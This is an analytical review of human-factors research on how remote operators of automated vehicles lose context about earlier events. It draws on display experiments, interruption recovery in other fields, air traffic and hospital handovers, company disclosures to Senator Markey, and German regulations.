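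Colley and colleagues conclude that it is enough to tell drivers that they must take over. Their combined score adds up the answers to four questions, but the question about the speed limit is more informative for a status display. In two of the groups that were given the limit, 16 of the 25 people recalled it correctly, compared with two of 25 in a group that learned only the reason for the takeover request. The combined score hides this large effect partly because it includes a question about the colour of the car in front, which no display could be expected to help with.

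This is the best evidence that people can pick up a rule from a display within seconds. But nine of the 25 people in each of the better groups did not recall the limit, even though the car had just given it to them. Participants had also been watching the drive for 50 seconds before the request, while a remote operator who has just connected would have more to take in at once.

### Extra views and hazard boxes

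More video does not necessarily improve understanding. In an experiment with 16 driving videos, Mutzenich showed people the forward view alone or with a rear-view picture, sound or both. Awareness was worse with the rear-view picture, most likely because people spent time on it that they needed for the road ahead. The picture showed current traffic behind the car, so the result is not evidence against showing past signs, but it is a reason for caution about giving the operator one more thing to watch.

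Operators may still ask for such a view. Six of the 14 experts in *Guiding, not Driving* wanted to see all round the vehicle or behind it, for example before a U-turn. The two results are compatible because a rear view is essential for turning round but distracting during most other tasks, so it makes sense to show it only when the operator needs it. It could also make sense to show a replay only when needed.

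In another experiment in her thesis, Mutzenich showed people 360-degree driving videos on a screen or in a head-mounted display, and they made faster and more accurate decisions with the head-mounted display. This is one of the few results about decisions rather than awareness, but both displays showed only the current scene.

Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner (2024) tried marking hazards on the video in *Evaluation of Different HMIs to Improve Operator Hazard Perception and User Experience*. Thirty-seven people each watched fifteen 30-second street videos at a mock-up of a remote driving desk. Nine of the videos contained a hazard. Some videos had boxes around possible hazards, some had boxes with a warning sign, and some had no markings.

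The hazards were of three kinds: a visible person who might do something dangerous, such as a pedestrian looking at a phone; a hidden person who suddenly stepped out; and a sign of hidden danger, such as a child's scooter between parked cars. The boxes marked what was already in the picture, and no version of the display predicted where anyone would go.

People rated the task as easier with boxes (2.2 versus 2.7 on a seven-point scale), but their ratings of how dangerous the situations were did not change reliably. They were slightly more likely to identify the hazard with boxes, though the improvement was clear only for objects that hinted at a hidden danger. Even with these objects, six people found the boxes misleading, and seven did not see an empty pushchair or a parked bicycle as a hazard.

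A box around an object draws attention to it without explaining why it matters. A picture of a road sign the vehicle has already passed could have the same problem, which is another reason to state how far ahead a lane ends instead of only showing the sign.

### Messages, timers and missing alerts

A remote monitor of several vehicles has to decide which need help. Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, asked 24 people to watch fleets of three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles for 15 minutes each. The participants did not drive or advise the vehicles, but could pass one to an imaginary colleague if it seemed stuck.

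For each vehicle, participants saw a video picture with a coloured border, a short message giving the reason for any stop, and a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary. The border normally turned amber after ten seconds, which participants had learned meant that the vehicle predicted the stop would be temporary. In the last event of each 15-minute trial, the researchers left out the amber alert.

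Bogg and Birrell expected people to miss more vehicles in need of help without the alert, but people intervened more often, whether the vehicle needed help or not. They explain this by a general urge to act when something seems unfinished, which the alert reduces by suggesting that the vehicle understands its situation. A simpler explanation is that people took amber as a signal to wait. Without the alert, the border presumably stayed green, which meant that the vehicle was moving, while the video showed it standing still. This contradiction gave monitors a good reason to suspect a fault.

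The missing alert always came at the end of a trial, so tiredness or practice may also have affected the result. Still, the result suggests that operators treat the lack of an alert as information, which is another reason for a status display to show when it may have missed a sign.

The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely people were to intervene, with a correlation of 0.83. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came when passengers were getting in or out, which took 45 seconds on average. Many participants said that a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stopped helped them decide, and some wanted updates on the passengers' progress. The timer gave them a little of the vehicle's recent history, but it was present in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether it improved decisions. It may have encouraged people to intervene too early. The timer is more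 useful when shown with the passengers' progress, such as "two passengers still boarding".

### The only test with past signs

The status bar in *Guiding, not Driving* shows road signs from earlier stretches of road and notices of upcoming events, such as a traffic jam. Tener and Lanir included them to give operators context they usually lack. They tested the design over video calls with 14 people, 12 of whom had operated ground vehicles remotely, many of them in the army. Participants clicked through a 175-screen prototype in which they dealt with a police roadblock, a busy junction and an obstacle in the road.

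Most participants liked the signs. One, the founder of a consulting company for automated vehicles, found them very useful "because you are landing [to the UI] from nowhere". This describes context loss precisely and comes from an experienced person, but it is still an opinion. Everyone used the same interface, the researchers measured usability and acceptance, and none of the three situations was designed to make the right answer depend on a past sign. The researchers also asked participants about the signs directly, so it is unclear how many would have looked at them unprompted.

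| Study | Past | Present | Predictions or plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graf, takeover interface | None | Video, obstacle, speed limit | Other road users' paths, destination |
| Graf, warning symbols | None | Places the software probably misread | None |
| Colley and colleagues | None | Speed limit, nearby vehicles | Roadworks ahead, countdown |
| Mutzenich, rear view | None | Rear-view video, sound | None |
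| Srinivasan and colleagues | None | Boxes around possible hazards | None |
| Wolf and Diermeyer | None | Signs, obstacles, vehicle status | The car's path and route |
| Bogg and Birrell | Reason for the stop, time since it began | Video | Whether the stop is likely to be temporary |
| *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* | Reason for the request | Video, map, technical state | Alternative routes |
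| *Guiding, not Driving* | Earlier road signs | View of the scene, obstacles | The car's path, coming events |

None of the three studies with an entry under "Past" removed that information to measure its effect. The closest tests of replay come from outside road traffic.

The gap may exist because researchers often start from existing interfaces. Wolf and Diermeyer collected 57 kinds of information from more than 60 interfaces and asked nine experts to rate them. The list had a category for predictions, with five entries, but no category for past events. The closest entry was an explanation from the vehicle. Experts considering remote driving rated it 1.4 out of 2 for the moment of takeover and 0.6 once the person was driving. Those considering remote assistance rated it 0.5 throughout. Each group had only four or five experts, so this is weak evidence that remote drivers need an explanation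 mainly at the start.

### Would a history display overload operators?

Every item on the screen competes with the live picture for attention. In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) studied what happens when operators are busy. The 34 participants had the kind of technical qualification German law requires for the job. They cleared a car to drive through a puddle, plotted a way round a parked vehicle and chose a new route past a closed road. In some trials they also listened to a series of digits and had to say whether each matched the digit one or two places earlier.

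When the digit task was harder, participants' self-rated awareness on SART fell from 7.6 to 6.0, on a scale from −5 to 13. Part of this drop follows directly from the SART formula, which subtracts the demand on attention. Mental workload rose from 6.5 to 10.3 out of 21, and participants took about seven seconds longer to finish. The experiment tested only one interface, so it cannot show whether seven screens were too many. The results do show that testing a display with undisturbed operators could make it look better than it would in a busy control room.

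Four of the 36 people in Wolf and Diermeyer's experiment complained of too much information, but several of the experts in *Guiding, not Driving* said the live video took most of their attention. A status display at the edge of the screen may therefore be more likely to go unread than to distract.

A history display can be very small, which is the best answer to the worry about overload. Two short lines about a speed limit and a closed lane are a much smaller addition than a second camera picture or Graf's extra touchscreen. The speed limit result from Colley and colleagues suggests that many people would take them in. But an operator who glances at the display even briefly could miss a pedestrian stepping out, so a fair test has to count the live hazards that operators miss.

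### Would operators trust it too much?

People tend to do what the vehicle suggests. In Bogg and Birrell's experiment, participants helped 92% of the time when a vehicle asked for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. It is sensible to follow messages that are usually right, so this is not necessarily undue trust. To measure undue trust, an experimenter has to include wrong messages and count how often people follow them.

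Wrong entries on a display are a realistic danger. Colley and colleagues cite a case in which hackers stuck a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign and two Teslas accelerated to 85 mph. A status display that relied on the same software would have shown a remote driver a speed limit of 85 mph.

Participants who faced a missing alert intervened more often when the border and the video disagreed, which suggests that they did not trust the system blindly. This is weaker evidence for past signs. A monitor can see that a vehicle is standing still, but an operator can't see a sign 240 metres behind the car, so the live video can't contradict a wrong entry. A small picture of the taped sign would help only if the operator looked at it.

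Colley and colleagues raise a more basic doubt: if the vehicle knew everything the operator needed to know, it could probably handle the situation itself. This is true of some requests, but a car can correctly read a temporary speed limit and report it, and still need the operator to judge whether it may drive round a fallen pallet.

### Could the prompt steer the answer?

The DLR workplace displayed a suggested action with each request, such as "Give Clearance" for the puddle. This saves time when the suggestion is right. But an operator who has just connected and knows nothing about the drive has little reason to disagree, and the study did not include misleading suggestions.

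Experienced operators sometimes object to what the interface offers. Four of the experts in *Guiding, not Driving* were reluctant to use the U-turn offered at the busy junction, because it would not get the car into the traffic it needed to join. They could see the problem on the screen, and the researchers had encouraged them to think aloud. An operator who has a queue of requests and cannot see a relevant sign might well accept the option.

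A history display can influence the operator's decision less if it gives facts instead of advice. "Sign 30 m back: wait for pilot car" leaves the decision to the operator, while "Lane clear, proceed?" strongly suggests an answer. Even a list of facts can influence the decision, because the software selects which ones to show. If the display lists the failed attempts to pass a lorry but not the oncoming bus that caused them, the operator may choose another route unnecessarily.

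### A trial of the history display

A trial of a recent-history display would need scenes in which the right decision depends on something that happened before the operator's session began. The most useful design would have two versions of each scene that end in the same live picture. In one version of a roadworks scene, for example, the car has passed a sign with an instruction to wait for the pilot car, so the operator should refuse its request to proceed. In the other version, the car has passed a sign that gives its direction priority, so the operator should approve the request.

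Half of the operators would see one version and half the other. Without the history, they could not tell the versions apart, so about half of their answers would be right, whatever strategy they used. Any reliable improvement on 50% would have to come from the added information.

Each operator would work under four conditions, in varying order:

- live video only
- live video only, with a compulsory wait as long as people typically spend on the status display
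- live video with a status display of two entries
- live video with a replay of the last minute at four times normal speed

The compulsory wait would deal with the problem in Graf's first experiment, where people with the interface also looked for longer.

Ten scenes per condition would be enough. In five, the answer would depend on the history. Four would contain a live hazard, such as a pedestrian behind a van, to show whether the display distracts operators. The last would have a faulty history, with the status display giving the wrong rule or the replay starting just after the sign. More faulty scenes would measure undue trust more precisely, but they would teach operators to distrust the display. In the DLR study, routine tasks took between 29 and 54 seconds on average, so 40 scenes would fit into a session of an hour or two, including questions and breaks.

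The main result would be the share of correct decisions. The researchers would also record how long operators took to answer after connecting, the live hazards they missed and the faulty entries they followed. A few SAGAT questions should cover the road before the session as well as the present scene. Half of the operators could get the prompt "May I go?" and the other half "What should I do?", which would show how much the wording influences them.

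The number of operators a trial needs depends mainly on the possible harm it has to detect. Suppose 64% of operators use the entry in the status display and the rest guess. That is the share who recalled the speed limit in the better groups of Colley and colleagues. Then 82% of decisions would be right (0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5), and about 31 answers per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. But if the display made operators notice 80% of live hazards instead of 90%, the same chance of detecting the drop would require about 196 answers per condition. With four hazard scenes per condition, that means 49 operators, or 52 to keep the four orders balanced, so a trial with 15 could easily detect the benefit and miss the harm.

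These figures are calculated as if every answer were independent, but several answers from one person are not, so a pilot study would have to refine them. Recruiting 52 professionals would also be hard, because Waymo had not many more than that on shift worldwide in early 2026. Most participants could be trained newcomers if a smaller group of professionals did the same scenes. The professionals might do better than newcomers without the display, because they know which signs usually come before roadworks, or worse with it, because they are used to answering in seconds.

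## What do interruptions and handovers in other fields show?

Naval crews, drone pilots, air traffic controllers and hospital doctors all have to take over or return to tasks that continued without them. Some experiments in these fields tested replays and lists of past events, which nobody has done with remote operators of cars. But people in these fields often have minutes for a handover and a colleague who can answer questions, while a remote operator may have only seconds and takes over from a machine.

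### A replay compared with a list

In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005) asked 35 people to monitor the simulated airspace around a warship on a map that showed about 50 aircraft at a time. Participants had to report significant changes, such as an unknown aircraft appearing, descending suddenly or coming within 50 miles of the ship. Each of three 15-minute scenarios contained about 36 such changes. Five times in each scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept moving.

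One group had only a plain map of the current situation. The other four groups had the same map with some help.

| Help | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A button replayed everything since the start of the last interruption, at 20 times normal speed | Slower than the plain map, with no fewer misses |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles also appeared on changed aircraft during the replay | Fewer misses than the plain map |
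| Lasting markers | The triangles stayed on the map until the participant reported the change | Fewer misses than either replay, but the most wrong reports |
| List of changes | A table gave the time, the aircraft and a short description of each change | No misses, the fastest reports and the fewest wrong ones |

People using the plain map took 23 seconds on average to correctly report a change that happened during an interruption, compared with 32 seconds for people using the simple replay and 10 for people using the list. People with the simple replay reported only about half of the changes, which is no better than with the plain map. St. John and Smallman (2006) report in *Getting Back Up to Speed* that people with the plain map missed 48% of the changes during interruptions.

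Each group had only about seven people, but the differences in missed changes were so large that chance is unlikely to explain them. The researchers had developed the list themselves, so it would be valuable for another team to repeat the study.

### Why a replay can disappoint

The playing time explains only part of the delay. At 20 times normal speed, two minutes take six seconds. But participants started the simple replay more than 30 times per scenario, about six times per interruption, so they probably watched the same period repeatedly.

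St. John and Smallman argue that a replay leaves the hardest part of the job to the viewer, who still has to notice the changes, now at high speed. Even without an interruption, people using the plain map missed 30% of the changes that happened while they were watching. The live situation also continues during a replay, so watching one effectively lengthens the interruption.

Participants used the replay as often in the last scenario as in the first, which suggests they did not realise it wasn't helping them. So a robotaxi company would learn very little about whether a replay button helps by counting how often its operators press it.

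The lasting markers showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so participants often guessed. Similarly, a remote operator would have to guess what a new sign required if the message were "New sign passed" rather than "Wait for pilot car".

These results favour a status display or an event timeline over a replay. However, the simulation's computer had a record of every change, so the list was always complete and correct. A car's software can miss a sign that a replay would still show. The task also differed from a road scene, because a child running behind a van is much easier to spot on video than one of 50 similar symbols changing course.

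The participants had also seen the airspace before each interruption. A remote operator who has just connected has no earlier view to compare with the present one, so a replay could help that operator more than it helped the participants.

St. John and Smallman also describe a test in which people supervised a mission and received messages from their team. New messages worked better when they appeared directly on the map, even though they cluttered it, than when people had to open them. The explanation is that someone who has just returned to a task has little more urgent to do than find out what has changed. This is even more true of an operator in the first seconds of a session, which is a good reason to show a rule in force immediately rather than behind a button.

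### Returning to four drones

Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006), in *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, suspected that the naval replay had done badly because it was poorly designed. Users could not choose which events to see, and the simple version did not highlight any. The team built a timeline with an icon for each event. Clicking an icon showed the map as it was at that moment. A second version could also play back any chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

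Nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes, with one of these versions or neither. Six times, they had to go to the next room and spend about two minutes finding places on an online map.

After three of the six interruptions, the best decision depended on what had happened in the meantime. In one case, a dangerous area lay across a drone's route and the student could send the drone round either side. The area had been moving south while the student was away, so the northern side was better. A remote operator with context loss faces a very similar problem, because two answers fit the current picture and the operator needs the history to know which is right.

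The students noticed 90% of events with a timeline and 75% without one, but the timeline made no reliable difference to decisions that depended on history. Scott and colleagues call the improvement in simple decisions significant, although the p-value was 0.102, which misses even their lenient threshold of 0.1. With nine people in three groups, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect, so it is weak evidence for or against the timeline.

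It is more useful for showing what the students did. After a simple change, those with a timeline tended to take longer because they checked it before acting, while the others acted straight away. After a complicated change, jumping between icons tended to be faster than watching the animation. Several students found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the icons for threats and targets, and used the icons for the drones' own status mainly to fill in a report afterwards.

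The students also struggled to relate past events to the current map. The researchers suggest drawing the events on that map. For a car, this could mean marking the end of a closed lane on the live video.

The University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations* describes a later study, by Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014), of commanders supervising a simulated team of drone operators. The commanders recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately with a recovery aid. This is encouraging, but they already knew the mission before each interruption.

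### The Predator B crash near Nogales

A handover can also fail because the new controls do not match the old ones. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B border-patrol drone crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona, but injured nobody.

The pilot was at an airfield, in a ground station with two almost identical consoles. Normally the pilot flew from one console while a Border Patrol agent operated the drone's camera from the other. On the flying console, one lever let fuel reach the engine when it was forward and cut the fuel off when it was in the middle. On the camera console, the matching lever adjusted the camera's iris, and people usually left it in the middle, which locked the iris.

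According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), the pilot took control at 3:00 a.m. after a briefing he called normal. About half an hour later, his console froze and he decided to fly from the camera console. The checklist required him to match the camera console's levers to those of the frozen console before switching, and to have a pilot in both seats. He did not use the checklist, and later said he was in a "hurry". Control moved to the camera console at 3:32:57 with its lever still in the middle. Four seconds later, the system displayed an engine-out warning.

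The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that the camera console did not normally show engine data on its main display, because a camera operator does not need it. Another screen showed the fault among several other warnings, and every fault triggered the same sound. A technician who heard the sound thought the satellite link had failed.

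The pilot and the technician concluded that this console had frozen too. They switched off the radio link so that the drone would climb and follow a preset route by itself, but it could not climb with its engine stopped. The NTSB found that the console was working, and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly.

Matching the position of one lever would have taken a few seconds and prevented the crash. The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor as probable causes. The pilot needed an instructor because he was not yet fully approved. He had flown this model for 27 hours, and his other 519 hours on drones were on an earlier model without that lever. But inexperience does not fully explain the crash. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew accidentally shut down the engine of a very similar drone after switching positions,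 and managed to restart it.

The same pilot flew before and after the switch, so unlike a remote operator who has lost context, he knew the flight's recent history. He missed the state of the equipment in front of him. A remote driver could face the same problem if the steering wheel in the office is straight while the car's wheels are turned.

After the crash, engineers proposed a lock that would prevent a switch while the levers were in different positions. In a session that lasts seconds, a lock is better than a checklist because it takes no time to read and still works when the operator is in a hurry. However, software can't check whether an operator's beliefs match a road sign the way it can check whether two levers match. It could require the operator to click on the rule in force before answering, but people who do this hundreds of times would probably soon click without reading.

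### The relief briefing in air traffic control

Air traffic controllers hand over live traffic to each other many times a day, usually so that one of them can take a break. Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008), in *En Route Operational Errors*, describe the procedure in the United States:

1. The incoming controller reads the latest notices, then watches the radar screen and the colleague at work.
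2. The outgoing controller gives a recorded spoken briefing, following a checklist.
3. The incoming controller takes responsibility.
4. The outgoing controller stays to watch, generally for less than 30 seconds.

Much of the checklist covers facts that are hard or impossible to see on the radar screen, such as aircraft that have permission to take off but are still on the ground, agreements with neighbouring controllers, and special requests. These facts affect what the controller should do next, just as a road sign that a car has already passed can affect what its remote operator should do.

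The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the incoming air traffic controller to ask whatever questions are necessary for "a complete understanding of the operational situation". A recent amendment in the FAA's *Explanation of Changes* directs controllers to keep the checklist on display throughout the briefing. One reason for a fixed procedure, according to the FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014), is that people brief each other in different ways. A vehicle's software would avoid this problem because it can present the same items in the same order every time.

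A complete briefing does not guarantee understanding. Bailey and colleagues warn that an incoming controller may rely on a feel for the airspace without working out the outgoing controller's plan, and so miss, for example, that an aircraft has to turn within the next ten minutes. Similarly, a remote operator who has seen hundreds of cars stuck behind lorries may choose a way round before reading why this car stopped.

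The fourth step is the easiest to copy. An ADS that keeps driving after it receives advice can keep checking for hazards, as Waymo's does when it rejects an unsafe suggestion. In remote driving, the ADS could keep monitoring the road for a while after the operator takes over and warn the operator about anything it had been tracking.

### Errors soon after a change of controller

Bailey and colleagues examined 1,965 cases between 2001 and 2004 in which US air traffic controllers let aircraft get too close to each other. Investigators listed the relief briefing as a factor in 455 of them. About 21% of these 455 happened in the controller's first ten minutes, more than in any other ten-minute period.

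Investigators recorded what was wrong with the briefing in only 37 cases. For errors in the first ten minutes, they cited a failure to use information from the briefing nine times and an incomplete briefing five times. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator can receive the right fact and still not act on it.

Bailey (2012), in *Analysis of En Route Operational Errors*, found that the early peak in errors comes largely from the way people had counted them, so the peak alone doesn't show that taking over is dangerous. Every controller who signs on starts the first ten minutes, but very few are still working two hours later, so there would be more errors early on even if the risk never changed. A fair comparison divides the errors in each period by the number of controllers still at work when the period begins.

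In 2006, Bailey compared error rates by time since sign-on at six US air traffic control centres, using 290 errors and about 1.4 million sign-ons. Based on these counts, there were 3.7 errors per 100,000 controllers in the first ten minutes, 3.4 in the second ten and 4.3 in the third. The rate rose to 5.1 after an hour, possibly because of tiredness.

Bailey tentatively suggests that 14 of the 52 errors in the first ten minutes could be related to the change of controller. But that estimate uses rates rounded to 0.004% and 0.003%. With the unrounded rates, the excess over the second ten minutes is only four or five errors, which could easily be chance.

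So there is no good evidence that controllers make more errors just after taking over. Remote operators still might, because controllers normally get a briefing first, which may keep their early error rate down. The ten-minute period in these figures is also much longer than a remote session. If the risk were three times as high in the first 20 seconds, the total for the first ten minutes would rise by only about 7%, which is too small to detect in these figures.

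### The I-PASS programme in hospitals

The best evidence that a better handover can prevent harm comes from hospitals, where doctors pass their patients to colleagues at the end of a shift. I-PASS is a programme for these handovers, named after the five parts of a good one:

- illness severity
- patient summary
- action list
- situation awareness and contingency plans, meaning what might happen and what to do then
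- synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back

Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a handover program with trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They studied 10,740 admissions in total, some before the program was introduced and some after. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after the change.

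The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the programme, so other improvements over the same period could have contributed. But harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the later patients were less ill. Errors fell clearly at six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, feedback and better written notes, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the five-part structure.

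In a 2023 follow-up, Starmer and colleagues introduced the programme at 32 hospitals, in both adult and children's medicine. Harmful events that doctors linked to handovers fell by 47%. This evidence is weaker than the first study's because it relied on trainees' own reports, but it suggests that adult wards benefit too. Even after 18 months of coaching, about a third of spoken handovers still lacked at least one of the five parts.

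Many remote sessions are shorter than two and a half minutes, so an operator would not have time for the whole procedure. The contingency plan would be the most useful part to keep. At the roadworks with the pilot-car sign, an operator who reads "If the pilot car arrives, follow it" knows what to expect and what to do.

Repeating the main points back every time would take too long, but software could prompt for confirmation only when an answer conflicts with a stored rule. If the operator approved the car's request, the screen could show, "Sign 30 m back: wait for pilot car. Go anyway?" This would add no delay when there was no conflict, though operators would learn to ignore the prompt if false warnings were frequent.

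### When the receiver cannot ask

An incoming controller can ask a colleague anything, and a doctor can explain again if the listener looks puzzled. A remote operator can get answers from a vehicle only to questions its designers prepared for, such as how long it has been waiting or what it has tried. With a language model, the operator could ask questions in ordinary words, and the model could search the recorded images for the answer. It might also find a sign the driving software had missed.

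But the empty lane at the roadworks gives an operator no reason to ask about signs. A good colleague would mention the pilot car without waiting for a question, and the vehicle's prompt would have to do the same. A short version based on I-PASS might be:

- Stopped for 40 seconds, two cars behind
- One lane closed by roadworks
- Sign 30 m back: wait for pilot car
- If the pilot car arrives, follow it

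An operator could read this in about eight seconds.

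## What do today's services and rules provide for?

None of the seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey in February and March 2026 described showing operators a message like this, or any other summary of the drive, when a session opens. The closest feature any of them has made public is Waymo's rewind function. German law's closest requirement is a duty to find out why a vehicle stopped before letting it drive on.

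### What operators see when a session opens

The letters are weak evidence of what an operator's screen lacks, because the senator didn't ask what the screen shows. A company that shows its operators a full history would have had no reason to mention it. The 14 questions covered matters such as how often operators intervene, where they work, their qualifications, latency, cybersecurity and record-keeping. Five of the companies also withheld operating details as confidential.

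| Company | What the operator receives, according to the company | Events before the session |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Requests that the truck sends in certain situations | Not described |
| May Mobility | Driving choices that the vehicle proposes | Not described |
| Motional | Outside cameras and sensors, "situational context" and a proposed plan | Possibly part of the context, which Motional does not define |
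| Nuro | Not described | Not described |
| Tesla | Video, sound and vehicle data | Not described |
| Waymo | A question, live outside cameras and a 3D view | Agents can rewind the camera feeds |
| Zoox | What the ADS sees and hears, and what it intends to do | Not described |

Waymo's agents can "rewind available feeds to understand the immediate scene better", according to *Fleet response* (2024), the company's public account of how they work. Waymo doesn't disclose how far back they can go, how often they rewind, or whether a recording ever opens automatically. The function may not be available to every agent, since Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that agents get only the tools they are certified to use, and some only check whether a car is occupied or clean. Waymo also referred him to the 2024 account in that letter, which suggests that the function still exists.

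At the roadworks with the pilot-car sign, rewinding the last thirty metres of the drive would show the agent the sign. But the agent has to think of doing so, and the car's question may give no reason to. Waymo gives the example of a car that encounters an unusual arrangement of cones and sends a question about which lane they are meant to close. An agent can often answer that correctly from the live picture. At these roadworks, however, the car could still take the open lane without waiting for the pilot car, which would be dangerous.

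Agents also have a reason to hurry. Waymo measures their performance by correctness and handling time, and Motional's measures include the time an agent takes to connect and resolve a request. Replaying earlier video adds to that time, and it would improve an agent's correctness score only if the reviewers watched that video too.

Motional's "situational context" could be anything from a two-word label to a list of failed attempts. Its agents have no access to the cabin's cameras, sensors or sound, so they can't see or hear that a passenger is ill or wants to get out. Tesla's operators can talk to a rider who asks for help. This could help the operator as well as comfort the rider, because the rider has been in the car throughout and may have noticed a sign or a police officer's signal. Tesla does not say whether its operators ask riders what they have noticed.

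Tesla's operators need the history more than most, because they can drive the car at up to 10 mph. They can also change its destination, restart its systems, or move it a short distance forwards or backwards. Before the car accepts direct control, Tesla's software checks that the car is stationary, the connection is good and the car's systems are working. Tesla lists no check on what the operator knows about the drive. It also wrote that stored vehicle data can't be accessed unless there is a safety-critical event, the user consents or the law requires it. If this restriction applies to operators, they could not replay the minute before an ordinary request about a blocked lane.

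### Records of the session

Aurora starts recording a session when a specialist opens the remote assistance tool, and links the recording to that person's user ID. May Mobility records its agents' screens throughout their shifts. Both could give an investigator the screen capture needed to explain a wrong answer. But Aurora's recording begins after the truck has passed the sign, so an investigator would also need the truck's own data from before the session to find out what the specialist missed.

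These records are for reviewers, and none of the companies wrote that operators can consult them during a session, though some would be useful then. May Mobility's vehicle log includes every proposal an agent makes, and a second agent needs those proposals when the same vehicle needs help again ten minutes later. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and Zoox records all its operators' inputs. These companies therefore already have the data on earlier operators' advice and would only have to display it.

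Video is harder to pass on. After a session ends, May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streamed to the agent, so the second agent couldn't watch that stream again. The vehicle may have its own copy, but the company doesn't say so.

### The senator's findings and the companies' reply

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey drew five main findings from the letters and from follow-up questions:

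- Every company refused to disclose how often its operators intervene.
- Waymo is the only one with operators overseas.
- Waymo is the only one in which a substantial share of operators have no US driving licence.
- Latency varies widely, and each company sets its own limit.
- Every company said its ADS would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin school bus case casts doubt on this.

None of the findings is about missing history, but the first is relevant to it. Without knowing the number of requests, people outside the companies can't estimate how many decisions might depend on events before the session. The findings about Waymo's overseas staff matter less here, since Waymo trains these staff on local road rules and even local drivers don't know about new temporary signs.

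The senator's staff paid much more attention to latency. They reported worst-case delays of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility and 333 at Zoox, and asked whether a delayed picture could have misled the agent in the school bus case. Zoox had said in its letter that even if an operator's picture or sound is "stale", the robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with ...".

This assurance covers a delayed picture, but an operator can lose context even without delay. The ADS can reject advice to ignore a sign only if it read the sign and stored the rule, in which case it could also have passed the rule on to the operator. If it missed the sign, it has no record that conflicts with the advice.

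The companies' assurances also differ in strength. Waymo wrote that its ADS can reject suggestions "if it deems it appropriate" and that it refuses unsafe path suggestions. The agent in Austin did not suggest a path, but answered "No" to a question about a school bus. Markey's staff summarise the letters as claiming that an ADS ignores all dangerous advice, and the Austin case contradicts that broad claim more clearly than it contradicts Waymo's own wording. Aurora's safety requirement is that its trucks must stay safe if a specialist fails to respond, for example by pulling off the freeway. This does not cover a wrong answer that sounds plausible, which is harder to handle than a missing one.

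### American rules and industry guidance

Markey's staff found no federal standards for remote assistance operations in the United States. Some companies have duties under state rules or individual permits which, as the companies describe them, concern who the operators are and how they are trained. Zoox says that its training meets a requirement of California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and that its federal exemption expressly permits remote guidance, with conditions on training and reporting. Nuro wrote that the department reviews Nuro's California operators and adds them to the company's permits.

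The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a programme of an SAE affiliate, released industry guidance in 2023 called the *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case*, which is not law. Aurora, which led the work on its definitions, says it conforms to the guidance. According to Aurora, the guidance separates remote assistance from remote driving and covers training and how to respond to a triggering event, the situation that makes a vehicle ask for help. The section on responding to these events would be a natural place to require that the assistant be told what led up to them, but neither Aurora nor Waymo mentions such a requirement.

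In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance against this guidance. The auditors spent several days at one of the centres, examined training and daily operations, and checked that agents were assisting and not driving. Waymo reports that the auditors confirmed its policies and practices follow the guidance. The audit is useful independent evidence about training and roles, but Waymo's summary doesn't include a test of whether agents get enough history, so it doesn't show that they do.

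### The duty to investigate a stop in Germany

Germany has binding rules for both remote assistance and remote driving. *Research Needs in Teleoperation* (2025), from Germany's federal road research institute (BASt), says that German law has allowed remote assistance since 2021 and assigns it to a "technical supervisor". Other places, such as France, the UK, California and Texas, have their own rules for automated vehicles.

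A presentation by DLR quotes the Road Traffic Act. If an automated car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for instance by crossing a solid line to get round a parked van, it must enter a minimal risk condition and propose manoeuvres. It must also supply "Daten zur Beurteilung der Situation" (data for assessing the situation) so that the supervisor can decide whether to approve a manoeuvre.

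A lawyer could argue that these data must include a sign the car has already passed whenever the decision depends on it, because the supervisor could not otherwise assess the situation. A manufacturer could reply that live video is also data for assessing the situation. The passage does not list what the car must send, so the argument for including past signs is reasonable but far from certain.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the regulation on approving and operating autonomous vehicles, sets a more explicit duty. It is in force, and the legislature last amended it in May 2026. Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must investigate what triggered it ("Auslösung") and whether it was necessary ("Notwendigkeit"), and document the result. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it,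 must provide the equipment the supervisor needs for this. A supervisor with only live video could hardly investigate a cause that is no longer in view.

But the duty concerns the reason for the stop, and other facts about the drive can matter just as much. A proper investigation would find the pilot-car sign if that was why the car at the roadworks stopped. But if the car stopped because the cones confused its software, the supervisor could establish and document that, then send the car into the open lane without learning about the sign. The duty also doesn't arise if a car sends a question while still driving, as Waymo's cars can, because the car has not entered a minimal risk condition.

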